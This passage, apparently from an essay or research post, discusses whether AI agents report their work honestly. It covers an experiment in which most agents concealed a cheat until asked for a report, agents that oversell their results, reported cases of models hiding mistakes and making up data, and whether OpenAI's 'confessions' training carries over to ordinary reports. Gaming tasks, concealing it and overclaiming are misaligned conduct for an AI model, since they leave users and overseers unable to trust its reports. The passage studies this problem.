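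This fits what agents do without special training. In Ghosh's experiment, every agent disclosed its cheat when asked for a report, but most had not mentioned it earlier. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes current models as sheepish when a user points out that they have oversold their work, but likely to do it again. The title of Garfinkle's (2026) article about notes by OpenAI agents that went rogue, *'Be transparent only if asked'*, suggests the same pattern.

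OpenAI's theory gives no strong reason to expect otherwise. Training rewards the confession for honesty, while the main answer's reward still comes from its own grader. Because the same weights produce both outputs, some honesty might spread from the confession to the main answer, but some overselling might also spread the other way. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model with confessions and another without, then comparing their ordinary final reports on tasks such as those in OverclaimBench.

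Barak and colleagues said in January 2026 that they wanted to try confessions on a larger scale. No replication appears to have been published since then, nor any report that OpenAI uses confessions in its products. In September, *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

A developer could also request a confession after every task and show it to the user. This would not require the agent's candour in confessions to carry over to its other reports. However, a user who sees the confessions may prefer an agent that has less to confess. If the developer then trains on users' ratings or loses customers to a rival, there will again be a penalty for admitting failure.
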